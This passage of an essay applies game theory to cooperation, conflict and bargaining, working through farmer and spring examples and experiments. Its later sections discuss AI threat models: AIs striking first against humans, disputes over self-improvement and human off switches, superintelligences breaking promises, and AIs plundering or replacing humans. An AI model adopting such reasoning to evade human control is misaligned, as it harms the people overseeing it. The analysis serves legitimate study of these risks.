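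One objection is that a sufficiently self-reliant agent could will a world without help. A farmer who always harvests 16 sacks gets 4 points alone and 3.16 by sharing equally with someone who always harvests 4. An agent who sometimes needs help may also reject a particular rule. If Bill had the good harvest 60% of the time, he would average 3.2 points alone, so he would prefer no sharing to equal sharing, even though he would need help in four years out of ten. He would still want some exchange of smaller gifts.

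Kant's defenders can reply that no human being can be sure of remaining self-reliant, since anyone may fall ill or grow old. This is a good reply about human beings, but it makes the argument depend on human limits, so on this interpretation the argument doesn't cover every possible rational agent.

### Bad luck or betrayal

In the coin-flip example, Rose can work out Bill's harvest from her own. If their harvests were independent, he could have a good year and tell her his crop had failed. Partial control then has a drawback as well as a benefit, because a bad result could come from either bad luck or betrayal.

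The cap game shows how large this loss can be. Suppose Bill and Rose can't see each other's moves, only a shared signal after each round. The signal is bad 10% of the time if both cooperate and 60% of the time if one defects. The payoffs in the original table are now averages over good and bad luck, so neither player can tell from their own payoff what the other did. The discount factor is 0.9. If they could see each other's moves, steady cooperation would be worth 30 to each.

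| Response to a bad signal | Is cooperation an equilibrium? | Value of the game to each |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | No | 10 |
| Both defect for 1 round | No | 10 |
| Both defect for 2 rounds | Yes | 27.1 |
| Both defect for good | Yes | 20.5 |

(Where cooperation is not an equilibrium, the table gives the value of constant defection.)

If the farmers ignore bad signals, Bill can gain 1 point in every round by defecting. One round of punishment reduces a defector's score by only 0.83 points on average, which is less than the gain. Two rounds reduce it by 1.46, which is enough to deter defection. Permanent punishment also works, but it wastes far more points because bad luck will eventually trigger it.

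In the two-round equilibrium, Bill and Rose never betray each other, so when a bad signal arrives, both know it was bad luck. They must still defect for two rounds. Both would be better off skipping this punishment, but if they expected to skip it, each would have a reason to defect beforehand.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) proves this result for a cartel whose firms agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others have produced, and the price can fall because demand is weak or because a firm has overproduced. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger level, all the firms raise production for a fixed time and then return to the agreement.

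In Green and Porter's model, such price wars hold a cartel together, though economists had usually taken them as signs that it was breaking down. Their example is a cartel in which weak demand has a 2.5% chance each week of triggering a ten-week price war. It would have about one price war a year, which is roughly the pattern Porter estimated for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. Even in normal times, the firms may choose to produce a little more than a monopoly would, since this makes price wars less frequent.

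Part of the loss comes from punishing everyone at once. In Green and Porter's model, firms cannot identify a cheat or punish one firm alone. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that a version of the folk theorem holds if the signals give enough information about who did what. Sufficiently patient players can then come close to full cooperation despite the noise.

### When people's choices misfire

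A single mistake can hurt players who retaliate at once. If two players both use tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other until another accident breaks the cycle. A more lenient player retaliates only after two defections in a row. If a cooperative partner defects by accident one time in eight, the chance of two accidents in a row is only 1 in 64.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people deal with such accidents. They recruited 384 people at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. In some sessions, the computer reversed each chosen move with a probability of 1/16 or 1/8. Players knew this probability and saw when their own move had been reversed, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

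The comparison between error rates used payoffs that strongly favoured cooperation. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 8. Fudenberg and colleagues measured leniency as the share of players who kept cooperating right after a partner's first defection. They measured forgiveness as the share who went back to cooperating after they had begun to punish.

| | No errors | 1 move in 16 misfires | 1 move in 8 misfires |
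|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Forgiveness | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| All moves that were cooperative | 78% | 82% | 59% |

People became more lenient and forgiving when moves could misfire. Many said afterwards that they had assumed a partner's first defection was an accident. With errors, people often waited for two or three defections in a row before retaliating, whereas without errors most used strategies that depended on at most the previous round. Cooperation fell only at the higher error rate, where Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised to find people no more lenient than at the lower one.

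Leniency also depended on whether players could gain from cooperating. In another treatment with an error rate of 1/8, a player who cooperated gave up 2 points and the partner gained only 3, so constant defection was the only equilibrium. Only 17% of players were lenient in that treatment. Kindness doesn't seem to explain much of the leniency in the other treatments, because people who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task were no more lenient than others. Camerer and colleagues replicated the study in 2016, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

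With the most favourable payoffs and an error rate of 1/8, a player who retaliated only after two defections in a row could expect about 29.7 points a game, compared with 29.0 for a player using tit-for-tat and 21.0 for one who always defected. But everyone playing the more lenient strategy is not an equilibrium. A player could exploit the others by defecting every second round, though hardly anyone in the experiment tried this.

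An estimated 23% of players in that treatment always defected, although this was one of the least profitable strategies. Fudenberg and colleagues think the noise made it hard to learn what worked. A player who expects others to defect regardless of what they do, and so almost never cooperates, will rarely see evidence against that belief.

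## Two armed rivals who can fight or settle

In the earlier cases, the worst Bill could do to Rose was keep what she gave him or refuse to help her, and she could still respond in the next round. But a fight may leave one of them permanently unable to respond.

Suppose Bill and Rose both claim a spring whose water earns 100 points a round. They are equally strong, and each spends 10 points a round on arms. They can settle by dividing the income according to what each could win by force, so each gets 50, or 40 after paying for arms. Either can instead start a fight, which destroys 40 points of that round's income and gives each an even chance of taking the other 60.

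If only this round matters, fighting makes no sense. Each can expect 30 from a fight, or 20 after subtracting what they spent on arms. Both would do better with any division that gives Bill between 30 and 70. Such a division exists even if one side is stronger. If Bill had a 70% chance of winning, he could expect 42 from a fight and Rose 18, so both would prefer any division that gave him between 42 and 82. The range is always 40 points wide because a fight would destroy 40 points.

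Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that settlements both sides prefer to war exist under very broad conditions. Explaining a war therefore requires showing why the two sides didn't find such a settlement, as well as what each had to gain by fighting.

### Why bargaining can fail

Fearon concluded that "essentially just two mechanisms" could prevent rational states from settling. One is private information. Suppose Bill and Rose each know something about their own forces that the other doesn't. Bill puts his chance of winning at 90% and expects 54 from a fight, while Rose puts hers at 80% and expects 48. Together they would need at least 102 to settle, but there is only 100 to divide.

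Optimism has to be strong to cause this fight, because fighting would destroy so much of the income. The two estimates have to add up to more than 167%. If fighting destroyed only 10 points, 111% would be enough.

Bill and Rose could try to compare their forces before fighting. But Bill would get a better deal by seeming stronger than he is, so Rose has reason to doubt what he tells her about his strength. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) accept that such doubt can start wars but doubt that it explains why some last so long. Civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average, by which time each side should know how strong the other is. The First World War also continued long after the trenches had made the stalemate obvious.

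Fearon's other mechanism is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. McBride and Skaperdas also list a third explanation, that the stakes may be impossible to divide, as when two claimants want the same throne. The claimants could toss a coin, which would give them the same odds as an even fight without the destruction. But the loser would still have an army, so they would need a way to make the loser accept the result. Indivisible stakes can therefore lead back to a commitment problem.

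### When a longer future leads to war

Now suppose that victory is final. The loser can never raise another force, so the winner gets the whole 100 in every later round and no longer needs arms. A fight is worth 20 to each rival in the round when it happens and 50 on average in each later round. Settling is worth 40 in every round. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Rounds left | Settle throughout | Fight now |
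|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 160 | 170 |
| 10 | 400 | 470 |

Bill and Rose settle if one or two rounds are left, are indifferent if three are left, and fight at once if four or more are left. A fight destroys 40 points once, but it saves the pair 20 points of arms spending in every later round.

Dividing the income differently wouldn't prevent a fight. With four rounds left, armed peace leaves 320 points to share, but each rival expects 170 from fighting. Any division would give at least one rival less than 170, and that rival would fight.

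If the spring never runs dry, fighting is better when

20 + 50d/(1−d) > 40/(1−d)

Multiplying by 1−d gives 20 + 30d > 40, so **they fight if d > 2/3**. In the cap game, Bill and Rose could cooperate if d was at least 1/3. At d = 0.5, they would therefore swap caps every week and share the spring. At d = 0.9, they could still swap caps but would fight over the spring.

An uncertain future can lead rivals to settle. If Bill and Rose value all rounds equally but the spring has a 40% chance of drying up after each one, d is 0.6 and they settle. If the chance is only 20%, they fight. A known last round also prevents a fight over the spring if it is close enough, even though it ruins cooperation between perfect reasoners in the prisoner's dilemma.

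Both would do better still without arms. Each would get 50 in every round, which is better than fighting at any discount factor. In the cap game, a trigger strategy can protect a deal like this because the victim can still punish a traitor. But if Bill secretly arms while Rose has no weapons, he gets 90 at once and 100 in every later round, and she can't punish him. The folk theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the players face the same game in every round, whereas a successful attack ends this game.

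Stergios Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos raised this possibility in a 1996 paper, *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (The "shadow of the future" is the influence of later rounds on what players do now.) According to McBride and Skaperdas, rivals in that model put more resources into conflict as the future matters more, but they have no option to settle. In 2000, Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas included settlement in a model with a known end. They showed that rivals may fight even if neither has private information or mistaken beliefs.

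McBride and Skaperdas extended the argument to an endless future. In their model, the two sides fight when d is greater than D/(D + E), where D is the amount a fight destroys in the round when it happens and E is the amount the two sides together spend on arms each round. For the spring, this threshold is 40/60.

The effect is stronger if the rivals choose how much to spend on arms. A longer future makes victory more valuable, so both sides buy more arms, which makes armed peace more expensive. By McBride and Skaperdas's formula, if Bill and Rose would each spend 10 a round at d = 2/3, they would each spend about 37 at d = 0.9.

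The argument is weaker if victory is expensive to maintain. If the winner still had to spend 10 a round to guard the spring, Bill and Rose would fight only when d was above 0.8. If guarding it cost 20, they would never fight. McBride and Skaperdas also cite their own earlier work, in which the main result still held when a side had to lose a series of small conflicts, rather than a single battle, before it was out of contention.

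Attitudes to risk matter even more. The model assumes that an extra point is worth the same to rich and poor. Suppose instead that Bill's and Rose's satisfaction, like the farmers', is the square root of what they consume. Settling gives each of them √40, or about 6.3, in every round. After a fight, each has an even chance of 100 or nothing, which gives an average satisfaction of 5. They would then settle no matter how long the future was.

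In some settings, threats may be able to support disarmament. In an earlier working paper, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) expected such settings to have both peaceful and violent equilibria for some discount factors. They thought the violent one more likely, because the peaceful strategies require more computation and often include punishments that both sides would rather cancel. If they are right, limits on reasoning may favour war here, although the same limits helped simple machines cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

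### Students who could split or flip

McBride and Skaperdas tested the model with 72 students at UCLA. Pairs of students competed for 100 points a round, and each student chose to "split" or "flip". If both chose to split, each got 50 points in every round, minus a fee of 30 that represented spending on arms. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and the loser lost 30. After that, the winner got 100 in every round and the loser got nothing.

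Each student made one choice per match, which applied to every round of that match. The chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, the same values Pedro Dal Bó used in his prisoner's dilemma experiment. With these payoffs, flipping is better on average when the chance of another round is above 1/3.

| Chance of another round | Average points from splitting | Average points from a flip | Choices to split | Matches settled |
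|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 73% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 55 | 37% | 13% |
| 3/4 | 80 | 155 | 34% | 8% |

A longer future made Dal Bó's students more cooperative, but it made these students more willing to fight. Even with no future, almost three-quarters of the choices were to split, but only about half the matches were peaceful, because peace required both students to choose to split.

Raising the chance of another round from 1/2 to 3/4 made little difference overall to how often students flipped, although it raised the average gain from flipping from 15 points to 75. The order of the treatments may have affected this. Flipping increased from 51% to 73% between these two values in the session where the chance rose step by step, but the figures were 59% and 57% in the session where it fell step by step. McBride and Skaperdas also suggest that some students disliked risk.

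Of the 72 students, 39 flipped more often at both of the higher chances of a second round than when there was none, as the theory predicts. Five never flipped, and three always did.

The rules didn't let the students lower the fee, talk to each other or change their minds later. The results are good evidence that people will gamble on a final victory when the only alternative is an expensive peace. Real rivals have more options, and the experiment can't show how often they would find a cheaper peace.

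### A rival who is growing stronger

The spring example doesn't depend on a change in the balance of power. Fearon described another commitment problem, in which one side is getting stronger and the other would rather fight now than bargain later from a weaker position. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested whether a longer future also makes this problem worse.

This example applies Tingley's numbers to the spring. In each round, Bill proposes a division and Rose either accepts it or fights. Rose has a 70% chance of winning a fight this round but only a 30% chance in any later round. A fight costs each side 20, and the winner keeps the whole 100 a round for the rest of the game. Neither side pays for arms in peacetime.

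If each round has a 0.7 chance of being followed by another, fighting now is worth about 213 to Rose. If she waits, Bill will be stronger and will need to offer her only 24 a round. Even if he gives her the entire 100 today, peace is worth only 156 to her, so she fights. If the chance of another round is 0.3, fighting is worth just 80, and she will accept any offer of about 73 or more today.

Bill would like to promise Rose more in later rounds, since a fight will cost him 20 as well. But she knows he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is stronger. He could solve the problem by borrowing against his future income and paying her about 157 now. McBride and Skaperdas point out that this kind of war depends on a limit to what one side can pay the other. Borrowing would not prevent the fight over the spring, because in that case armed peace is worth less to the two sides combined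 than war.

In Tingley's experiment, 36 people played with the 0.7 chance and another 36 with the 0.3 chance. In theory, every first offer should lead to a fight in the first group and none should in the second. People first played against each possible opponent in turn, and then did so again:

| First offers rejected | 0.7 chance of another round | 0.3 chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% |
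| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of at least 70, first time through | 43% | 24% |
| Offers of at least 70, second time through | 61% | 35% |

When the future was longer, people rejected clearly more of the generous offers from the start. Across all offers, a longer future made no visible difference until people had practised, and even then the difference was only weakly significant. The overall result was weaker partly because proposers in the 0.3 group offered only 63 on average the second time through, when they needed to offer 73. Many of the rejections in that group were therefore correct responses to poor offers, according to the theory.

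### Arms that make fighting more destructive

A fight over the spring destroys 40 points however heavily Bill and Rose arm. On this assumption, an arms race makes war more likely. If each spent 20 points a round on arms instead of 10, they would fight when d was above 1/2 instead of 2/3.

Smith, Houser and colleagues, in *The Costs of Conflict*, object that this treats a fight with fists as being as destructive as a fight with tanks. Suppose a fight always destroys twice what the two sides together spend on arms in a round. Doubling that spending would then double both the cost of war and the cost of peace, and the threshold would stay at 2/3. If destruction grew faster than spending, heavily armed rivals would have less reason to fight than lightly armed ones.

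Smith and colleagues, including the economist Peter Leeson, compared the two assumptions in an experiment with 108 students at George Mason University. Each student bought up to five units of arms, saw how many the other had bought, and then chose whether to cooperate or fight over 100 points a round. Their arms determined how they split the points if both cooperated and each student's odds of winning if they fought. As in the UCLA experiment, a student who cooperated had to keep paying for arms, while the winner of a fight did not. There was a 3/4 chance of another round.

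In one version, a fight permanently reduced the resource by 10 points for every unit of arms that either student had bought. In the other, it reduced the resource by 10 points in total. The table gives the percentage of choices to fight:

| | Destruction grows with arms | Fixed destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of arms costs 10 | 38% | 72% |
| Each unit of arms costs 30 | 55% | 70% |

When arms were cheap, linking destruction to arms raised cooperative choices from 28% to 63%. But students in the linked version bought about three units of arms each, so a fight between two of them would typically destroy 60 points a round, compared with 10 in the other version. They may have fought less only because fighting was more destructive. A version with a fixed loss of 60 would better test whether the link itself matters.

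Cheaper arms also led to fewer fights when destruction grew with arms. Smith and colleagues attribute this to students buying more arms, which made fighting more destructive. Students still spent less on arms at the low price, averaging about 30 each per round, compared with about 60 at the high price.

### Agreements between rivals

An obvious reply to all these models is that the rivals should agree to limit their arms, though they don't have to disarm completely. With d = 0.9, Bill and Rose would settle if they could each hold their spending to about 2.2 a round instead of 10, assuming a fight would still be even and just as destructive.

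The difficulty is making sure both keep to the limit. Suppose they disarm completely and let inspectors look for hidden weapons. If the inspectors catch Bill rearming, Rose can rearm in time to fight him on equal terms. With d = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 500 to each. Cheating is worth 990 to Bill if the inspectors miss it and 470 if they catch him. To deter him, **the inspectors must catch at least 94% of attempts**. With d = 0.99, they must catch more than 99%.

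This required detection rate is far higher than in the single cap game, where the inspection of computer programs had to catch only one switch in three. Bill could win the whole spring by cheating, and he would lose only 30 points if caught, because he would then face the same fight as without an agreement. Also fining him 500 would reduce the required detection rate to 48%, but somebody would have to be strong enough to collect the fine.

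McBride and Skaperdas likewise conclude that rivals who can't develop enough trust may need courts or other third parties to enforce long-term agreements. They expect that people who value the future more will have more reason to build such institutions, even though these are expensive and slow to develop.

This is only partly true in the spring example. A court that could guarantee disarmament would be worth 20 points to each rival at d = 0.5, because it would save them the cost of arms. Its value rises to 30 at d = 2/3, then stops rising. Above that point, Bill and Rose would fight without a court, so the court saves each of them only the cost of one fight.

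Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, proposes that rivals divide what they want according to each side's chance of winning a fight. Such a power-weighted compromise can benefit both sides even if fighting would destroy nothing. In one example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means removing most habitats. If each side has an even chance of complete control, each can expect 50% of what it wants. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and the diversity of species. The welfarists could then remove most of the other wildlife, giving each side about 60% of what it wants.

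Power-weighted compromise favours the stronger side, and Tomasik sees no way to avoid this. A fairer division would not be stable if the stronger side could get more by fighting. Each side can have reason to compromise even if it has no sympathy for the other's values.

Rivals can agree to compromise and still disagree about the terms. If Bill had a 70% chance of winning the spring in a single round, dividing the income by strength would give him 70 and Rose 30. Another rule, the Nash bargaining solution, would give each of them what they could expect from fighting plus half of the 40 points they save by settling, which comes to 62 for Bill and 38 for Rose. Both prefer either division to fighting, but Bill prefers the first rule and Rose the second. If neither gives way, they may end up fighting over the difference.

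Tomasik also describes agents who would reject any such compromise. Suppose an agent values a resource by the square of its amount. It would value half the resource a quarter as much as the whole, so it would prefer a 50% chance of getting all of it. People can also become less willing to compromise over something sacred to them if someone offers them money for it, although they may accept a concession on another sacred value.

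Compromises can be rare even where they look easy. Tomasik quotes a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate redirect some of their offsetting spending to a cause they both support. Tomasik suspects this doesn't happen because each side overestimates its own effectiveness, or because the less effective side won't accept a worse exchange rate, which would mean admitting it is less effective. Both explanations resemble Fearon's explanation based on private information.

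A compromise that everyone accepts must still be enforced. Tomasik notes that peaceful societies do this with contracts and courts, but that an agreement is much harder to maintain if one side may later gain complete control. For factions spread across distant regions, he suggests keeping a mixture of them in every region so that each can restrain the others. This addresses the weakness of disarmament in the spring example, where the victim of a successful betrayal can no longer retaliate.

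### Conflict involving advanced AI

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) apply the same analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work that people do. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, they argue that AGIs might be unable to avoid some conflicts even when every AGI involved would have preferred another outcome. AGIs might also not mind a conflict that is bad for humans, for example if they value a rival's losses for their own sake.

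The spring example supports the first concern, since Bill and Rose reason correctly there and still fight. They have no way to bind themselves. AI systems might have one that people don't, if they could show each other code that rules out rearming. But each would still need to know that the other would run the code it had shown, and judging by the inspection figures, it would need to be very sure.

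In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that war between AIs and humans would be relatively likely if the AIs had goals that conflict with ours, could reason strategically and were about as powerful as humanity. One reason is that the two sides would find it hard to agree on who would win. Scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of military victory, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to serve as a guide. Some people might also refuse to believe that an AI could win.

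Power would also probably shift, as in Tingley's experiment. If AIs were becoming more capable, humans would have reason to fight early, and AIs that expected this would have reason to strike first. Some of the most important disputes would be about power. Goldstein's examples are whether AIs may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off switch. A compromise on either question would change what each side could demand in the next negotiation.

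Goldstein's third concern is that a war might be hard to limit. He gives the following payoffs, with the AIs' payoff first:

| | Humans limit the war | Humans wage total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs limit the war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **AIs wage total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but each should do so only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies have often relied on conventions that both sides recognise, such as sparing civilians or stopping at a river. Goldstein calls these "focal points" and argues that they work best when each side has something similar to lose. AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing ours.

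These arguments treat AIs as one side and humanity as the other. Goldstein replies to the objection that AIs would have no government by noting that most modern wars are civil wars, which require much less organisation. Even so, AIs with different goals might side with different groups of humans, and bargaining would then involve many parties with changing alliances.

Goldstein's remedies follow from his three causes. Humans could measure AI capabilities better, limit how fast they grow, and make AIs more similar to us so that both sides would recognise the same limits. More trade would give both sides more to lose from war. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that any war could focus on its borders. But if the AIs used the territory to build more computing capacity, the concession could produce the shift in power that makes early war attractive.

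## A strong agent and a weak one

In the fight over the spring, Bill and Rose were equally strong, so each risked losing everything by attacking. Suppose instead that Bill can take whatever Rose has at no risk to himself. He then has reason to cooperate only if he gains more by cooperating with her than by taking from her.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. On this view, people are never so unequal in power that the strong have nothing to gain from peace.

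David Hume imagined a case without this rough equality, in which people live alongside creatures who can reason but are far too weak to resist, or to make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* explains that these creatures could obey orders, give up possessions and resent their position. But Hume thought they would have no share in the conventions that create rights and duties, because society "supposes a degree of equality". Only kindness would restrain their masters. Gauthier's constrained maximisers would not help these creatures either, since such agents cooperate only when it benefits them more than mutual defection would.

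### Whether cooperation serves every goal

Some writers on AI have argued that a powerful machine would cooperate whatever its goals were. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes two versions of the argument. J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AIs would behave ethically in order to gain from trade. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal, so intelligent agents will tend to become ethical.

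Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways in which greater intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well. The AI might find treating them well useful, it might keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or it might value human welfare for its own sake. They thought all three insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately brought them about. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarised Fox's objection to the first way. Benevolence is useful to an agent when others can monitor, punish and reward it, and people may be unable to do this to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

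*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same objection to a bargain in which people let an AI become superintelligent and it promises them a large share of the universe's resources in return. Once the AI is superintelligent, nobody can punish it for breaking the promise, and it probably won't value promise-keeping for its own sake. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem, because one side becomes overwhelmingly powerful after the deal.

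The objection is strong as far as punishment goes. But Rose may be able to reward Bill even if she can't hurt him. If he wants the grain she grows, she can grow less of it.

### An agent that leaves no region alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model to test whether a powerful agent would trade with people, ignore them or take what they have. They divide the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. At each step, a single agent decides how much of its resources to assign to each region. The resources in a region determine what the agent can do there, and its actions may use resources up or produce more. Resources include energy and matter, but also techniques and the means to travel. The agent always chooses the plan that leads to the final state with the highest total value, which is the sum of the values it places on each region.

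Even if the state of the region where Rose lives makes no difference to the agent, the agent might still have a use for what the region contains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that may need resources but never uses them up, and that produces new ones at some point. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy that went into them. (By the formal definition, every step must return what the agent put in, so a step has to be long enough for the panels to do that.) A "free lunch" needs no resources to begin. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan doesn't need in those regions.

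They prove three theorems, which in this example mean the following:

1. If Rose's region offers a cheap lunch that is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, at least one best plan extracts resources from her region. Adding the lunch to the plan costs the agent nothing elsewhere.
2. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan extracts resources from her region.
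3. The second result still holds if the agent does care about Rose's region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

Suppose the agent can get 100 points from the other regions without Rose's resources and 106 with them. If the state of her region is worth between 0 and 5 points to the agent, leaving her alone brings at most 105, while extracting the resources brings at least 106, even if doing so ruins the region. If the state of her region could be worth up to 10 points, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do.

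"Extracting resources" here covers any action that produces a resource the agent had not put into the region, so buying grain from Rose counts as well as stripping her land. The theorems therefore show only that the agent won't ignore her. It may trade with her or rob her, depending on which brings in more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the agent will trade with people while trade is the easiest way to get resources from them. They think it is reasonable to assume trade is easiest only if the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. This is close to Hobbes's point about the weak joining forces.

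A toy universe shows what happens to a region when nothing restrains the agent. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and may value them more in some regions than in others.

Suppose Rose's region reads 0101, which is how she likes it, and the only other region reads 0000. If the agent cares only about the other region, it burns all four of Rose's bits and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111. If it cares about both regions, but twice as much about Rose's, it burns bits in the other region and turns hers into 1111. In both cases she loses her pattern, because the agent's interest in her region doesn't depend on what she wants.

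One reply is that space contains so many resources that a powerful AI would not need to compete with people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that it could take resources from both space and Earth. It would leave Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, and every square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. This is a good answer if the agent has spare capacity. But if each of its machines could achieve more in the asteroid belt, its best plan would not include sending them to gather resources on Earth, and people might be safe for a while.

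Benson-Tilsen and Soares also point out two gaps in the model. First, it doesn't cover bounded agents. They expect that a sufficiently powerful bounded agent would strip the same regions if it could work out how, but the model can't show when it would start. Second, the agent is separate from its environment. It has no computer that Rose could switch off, and other agents appear only as things whose behaviour it can predict. The model therefore leaves out limits on reasoning and on power over one's surroundings, which might give a real agent reason to cooperate.

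### A ruler who wants next year's harvest

An agent that wants as many resources as possible might get more from Rose's land if she works on it. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) develops this possibility for an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. The AI gets stronger from one model to the next.

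In the first model, people can still punish the AI for stealing, and they will if they lose less by punishing it than by putting up with the theft. If they would lose 5 points from a theft and 3 from punishing it, the threat is credible and the AI buys its zinc. If they would lose 8 points from punishing it, they put up with the theft, so the AI steals.

In the second, nobody can punish the AI, but people can move some of their production to the territory of equally strong rival AIs. The AI takes only part of what people produce so that they stay.

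In the third, people can't leave. Thompson uses the economist Mancur Olson's 1993 argument about bandits and rulers. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who settles there and drives out the other bandits takes only part of each harvest, because the villagers would otherwise have no reason to grow much the next year.

Suppose Rose's farm yields 10 points of grain a round. If Bill takes 6, she keeps 4 and goes on farming. If he takes all 10, she grows very little afterwards, and he can get only 2 a round from her. Taxing her is at least as good for him as plundering her when

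6/(1−d) ≥ 10 + 2d/(1−d)

Multiplying by 1−d gives 6 ≥ 10 − 8d, so **Bill taxes if d ≥ 0.5**. In general, the threshold is (S−T)/(S−s), where S is what he gets from plunder, T is the tax and s is what he gets in each round after plunder.

| Discount factor d | Value of taxing | Value of plundering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.7 |
| 0.9 | 60.0 | 28.0 |

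The same formula applies to the AI with rivals, except that s is then what it can still collect after people have moved. In both models the AI never trades, because it always does better by taking part of the harvest than by buying it. Thompson calls taxation a kind of theft. Rose is better off being taxed than if Bill plundered her, but taxation is a much poorer sort of cooperation than swapping caps.

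A ruler may gain by limiting his own power. Suppose Rose would work harder and grow 14 points of grain if she were sure of keeping half. Bill would then get 7 a round instead of 6. But he could also seize all 14 at any time, so the threshold would rise to (14−7)/(14−2), or about 0.58. Unless something else stops him from seizing the grain, he has to be more patient to keep to the more generous arrangement.

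Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Those traits mean only that it could have a long future. It might still prefer resources now to resources later, or expect a rival to displace it soon.

### The last harvest

Olson's argument depends on there always being another harvest. Suppose Bill and Rose both know that he will rule for exactly 100 rounds, and he doesn't discount the future. In round 100 he has no later harvest to protect, so he will take everything. If Rose foresees this, she will grow so little in that round that he gets only 2.

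By backward induction, Bill would plunder her in every earlier round too, so she never grows much. He gets 200 in total, but would have got 600 by taxing her throughout.

If Rose doesn't foresee any of this, Bill taxes her for 99 rounds and then takes her entire last harvest, for a total of 604 points. She keeps 4 points in each of the 99 rounds. Both are far better off than if she had reasoned correctly.

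An uncertain end damages cooperation less than a known one. If Bill values all rounds equally, taxing is worthwhile as long as each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. He would also have reason to preserve the farm if he could sell his position or leave it to an heir.

### Payment before the work

Thompson's fourth model gives the AI only one chance to take anything. It draws on Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People move first. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI can then steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay them now for zinc they will produce later.

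If the AI would gain 6 points from the zinc after subtracting what it pays, and could gain 3 by ignoring people and doing something else, it pays in advance when its discount factor for the delay is at least 3/6, or 0.5. Otherwise it ignores them, and they remain poor. Thompson argues that people can therefore benefit from trade with an AI they can't punish or escape, even if they deal with it only once.

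This depends on what the AI can do once the zinc exists. In Thompson's game, the AI collects what people owe, and seizes what they have only if they break their promise. But an all-powerful AI could collect the zinc and then take back its payment, so the payment would have to be something people had already used up, such as food or medicine. The AI could also threaten to hurt people unless they worked, which the game doesn't allow.

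Thompson concludes that full predation happens only when people can't punish the AI or leave, and the AI is impatient. In all these models, though, the AI wants something that people produce.

### When the weak can be replaced

In the farming example, Bill taxes Rose instead of plundering her farm because it would yield much less after being plundered. Suppose he could instead take her harvest and land and spend 12 points on a machine that brings him 8 points a round, starting next round. He would get 10 − 12 = −2 points now and 8 in every later round.

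| Discount factor d | Tax Rose | Plunder Rose | Replace Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 30.0 | 18.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.9 | 60.0 | 28.0 | 70.0 |

Bill now taxes Rose only if his discount factor is between 0.5 and 0.8. Below that range he plunders her, and above it he is patient enough to invest in getting rid of her. As in the fight over the spring, a long future makes it worthwhile to take a loss once for a gain in every later round.

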